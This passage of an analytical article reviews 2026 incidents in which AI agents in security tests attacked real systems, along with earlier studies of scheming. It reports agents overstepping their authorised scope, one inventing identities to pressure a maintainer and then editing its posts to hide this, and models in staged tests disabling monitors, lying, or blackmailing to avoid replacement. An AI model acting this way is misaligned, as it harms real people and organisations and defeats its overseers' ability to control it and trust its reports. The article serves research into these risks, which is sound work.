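| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

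AISI calls this behaviour new because it had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It also had not expected an agent to go so far or keep going for so long. These are reasons to think the behaviour was new to AISI, but they don't show that earlier models would never have done it. AISI says it gave earlier generations internet access too, and it is now checking old tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. It discovered the July incident through a general security alert, because it had no system for watching the agents while they worked.

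The table is weak evidence about how Mythos 5 and Sol differ, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. If the runs had been independent, a difference as large as the one between the two models would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

The design of the test also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI had assumed there was no clear need to give such instructions to models with safety training. The faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve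 the challenge within the rules.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation

AISI later compared two OpenAI models in a full simulation, where agents could not reach real targets. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the agent tampers with software that the target gets from someone else. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for Astra.

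These percentages combine how often a model tries such an attack with how often it succeeds. If both models tried it in 30% of runs, Astra would reach 29.2% by succeeding in nearly all its attempts and Sol would reach 6.3% by succeeding in about a fifth, so the gap would come entirely from skill. If both models succeeded whenever they tried, the gap would come entirely from Astra's greater willingness to try. The risk to the target is higher in either case, but only the second would be a change in what the model chooses to do.

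### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, models gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

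The three models involved reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Runs | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

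The internal research model was the newest of the three. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but that this was not a controlled comparison. The three models had different tasks and evidence, and two appear in only one run each. The newest model had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company before it stopped. If the pattern holds, it is the opposite of AISI's simulated result, in which the newer model attacked more often.

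Unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which exploited previously unknown weaknesses, Anthropic's models used only basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. Earlier models might well have managed the same with internet access. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It has an interest in this reading, but the false prompts support it for runs where the model believed it was in a simulation. They support it less well for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that a system was real.

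The six runs are about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched, whereas one in 12 of AISI's runs contained unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 appears in both sets, so differences between models can't explain all of this gap. AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard challenge. Anthropic searched a large and varied archive for only one kind of event, access to a real organisation's systems.

### Staged tests before 2026

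Researchers had seen agents deceive people in artificial settings well before these incidents. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave six models a goal, then let them discover in documents they read during the task that their developers wanted something else. Five schemed in at least one scenario, for example by switching off a monitoring system or lying about what they had done. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal.

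Agents were therefore able to deceive before Mythos 5 or Astra, even when they ran on much less capable models. However, the researchers had designed those situations so that misconduct was an obvious option. In AISI's test, the agent found the software project, researched its maintainers and made up the false identities itself, over a long series of steps. That requires more skill and persistence than sending one threatening email, even if the willingness to deceive is the same.

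*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. It covers eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered all of it, and would apply outside the laboratory, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with a serious failing on any of these points counted as speculative. A study with mostly moderate doubts could support a rating of at most "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" for a property.

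The reviewers rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception got the same rating and had the broadest evidence of the eight properties. Self-replication was rated "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. The reviewers also think their selection probably favoured striking results, which makes their cautious verdict more notable.

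The incidents of 2026 are too recent for the review to cover. Unlike the staged tests, they involved real companies and people, so they can establish that an agent is capable of an action against real targets and will sometimes take it. But no one planned them as experiments. They have no control group and often no known number of opportunities, so they provide little evidence of how the tendency changes from one model to the next.

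### Sceptics and their critics

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that agents sometimes reach their goals in ways their operators did not intend, but he does not think AI has become too intelligent for people to control. He also suspects AI companies of using the incidents to advertise how capable their systems are. The security expert Bruce Schneier answered that similar behaviour had since appeared in other tests, including AISI's, which made the idea of a publicity stunt hard to believe.

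Schneier has the stronger argument about publicity. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its involvement, and AISI is a government body that sells no models. METR examined OpenAI's records without payment, although it accepted free computing credits and OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report. But none of this contradicts Thickstun's other point, because the incidents can be genuine without being the start of runaway AI. Schneier himself, in CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in an unexpected and sometimes harmful way, which is close to the old problem of reward hacking.

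*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports a similar disagreement. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute sees the incidents as another case of machines finding shortcuts. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research and worked on the 2024 scheming study, stresses that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorised. He thinks the problem may be hard to solve, because the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it and still have not managed to.

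Hobbhahn's argument would be stronger if the cases were independent. Anadolu reports that Meta's model breached another company's systems in a test run by Irregular, which also worked with Anthropic. Some of the similarity between developers may come from how Irregular set up its tests. But *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions an earlier AISI finding that every frontier model AISI tested for cheating had cheated, which supports the view that the tendency is widespread.

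Mitchell's point does not cover every case either. Anadolu describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class. Without being asked to hack anything, the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. This is one reported case without published logs, so it can't show how common such behaviour is outside security tests.

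### Weighing the explanations

Six things could explain why so many incidents came to light in 2026, and more than one of them probably played a part.

| Explanation | Best evidence for it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More capable agents | Agents exploited unknown weaknesses at Hugging Face, and Astra completed more simulated attacks than Sol | Anthropic's models needed only basic techniques |
| Training that rewards finishing the task | Probing and unauthorised communication rose during an OpenAI training run | OpenAI did not compare this with a run under different rewards |
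| Missing safeguards | OpenAI's usual scaffold and system prompt could cut attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold | OpenAI measured this itself, on one test |
| Internet access by accident | Anthropic's models had an open connection that nobody knew about | OpenAI's agents made their own way out, and AISI gave access on purpose |
| More runs | OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once | AISI saw unauthorised actions in only 122 runs |
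| Better detection and disclosure | Anthropic found incidents going back to April only after it searched for them | Hugging Face noticed its intrusion without any such search |

Safeguards had the largest effect that any of these organisations measured. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran in the ordinary ChatGPT scaffold with its usual system prompt. By comparison, Astra's rate in AISI's simulation was less than five times Sol's. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that the conditions an agent runs under can matter more than which of two recent models it uses.

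Better detection accounts for some of the rise in reported incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. If OpenAI had not disclosed its incident, Anthropic might not have searched its own records, and the public would have heard of fewer cases though just as many had happened.

The evidence fits more skilled agents acting on an old tendency better than it fits agents with a new kind of motive. Agents had cheated on tests and deceived people for years, and in 2026 they were mostly still trying to complete the task they had been given. The most visible change was in how far they could get. Better hacking skills gave them more routes, longer runs gave them time to find those routes, and the message board let them share what they found. Some agents were also willing to harm their own chances for the sake of the group, which is harder to explain this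 way because it doesn't follow from wanting a high score. OpenAI believes the communication was a side effect of training agents to cooperate, and this willingness may be one too, but METR did not investigate how it arose.

### The comparison nobody has run

To separate ability from inclination, researchers would need to test models with different levels of ability, ideally several sizes from one family, using the same simulated internet, instructions, safeguards, scaffold and token budget. As in a test for strategy changes, they would set the categories beforehand and have the records sorted blind.

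Researchers comparing models should count attempts as well as successes, and separately test what each model can do when it has permission. Suppose a small model carries out an attack in 40% of runs when told that the attack is allowed, but never tries it otherwise, while a larger model often tries it without permission. That would be evidence that the larger model has an inclination the smaller one lacks. If both models try equally often without permission and only the larger one succeeds, the difference is in skill.

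Half the tasks should be solvable and half impossible, because much of the activity at OpenAI came from agents that could not succeed honestly. Some runs should keep the usual safeguards on, to test whether they work equally well for weaker and stronger models. The researchers would also have to check whether stronger models recognise the simulation more often.

Such an experiment needs many more runs than AISI's. Researchers would need about 200 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one that takes unauthorised actions in 2% of runs and one that does so in 8%. Studying groups of agents takes more resources, because 1,000 agents that share a message board influence one another and count as one observation. Researchers would have to run many separate groups and vary their size.

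The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for investigations into whether such behaviour emerges suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforced it. Developers could answer part of this by running saved versions of a model from different points in its training in the same closed environment to see when the behaviour begins. Repeating the test with a smaller and a larger model trained by the same recipe would show whether the behaviour begins earlier in the larger one, or whether the larger one does something the smaller one never does.
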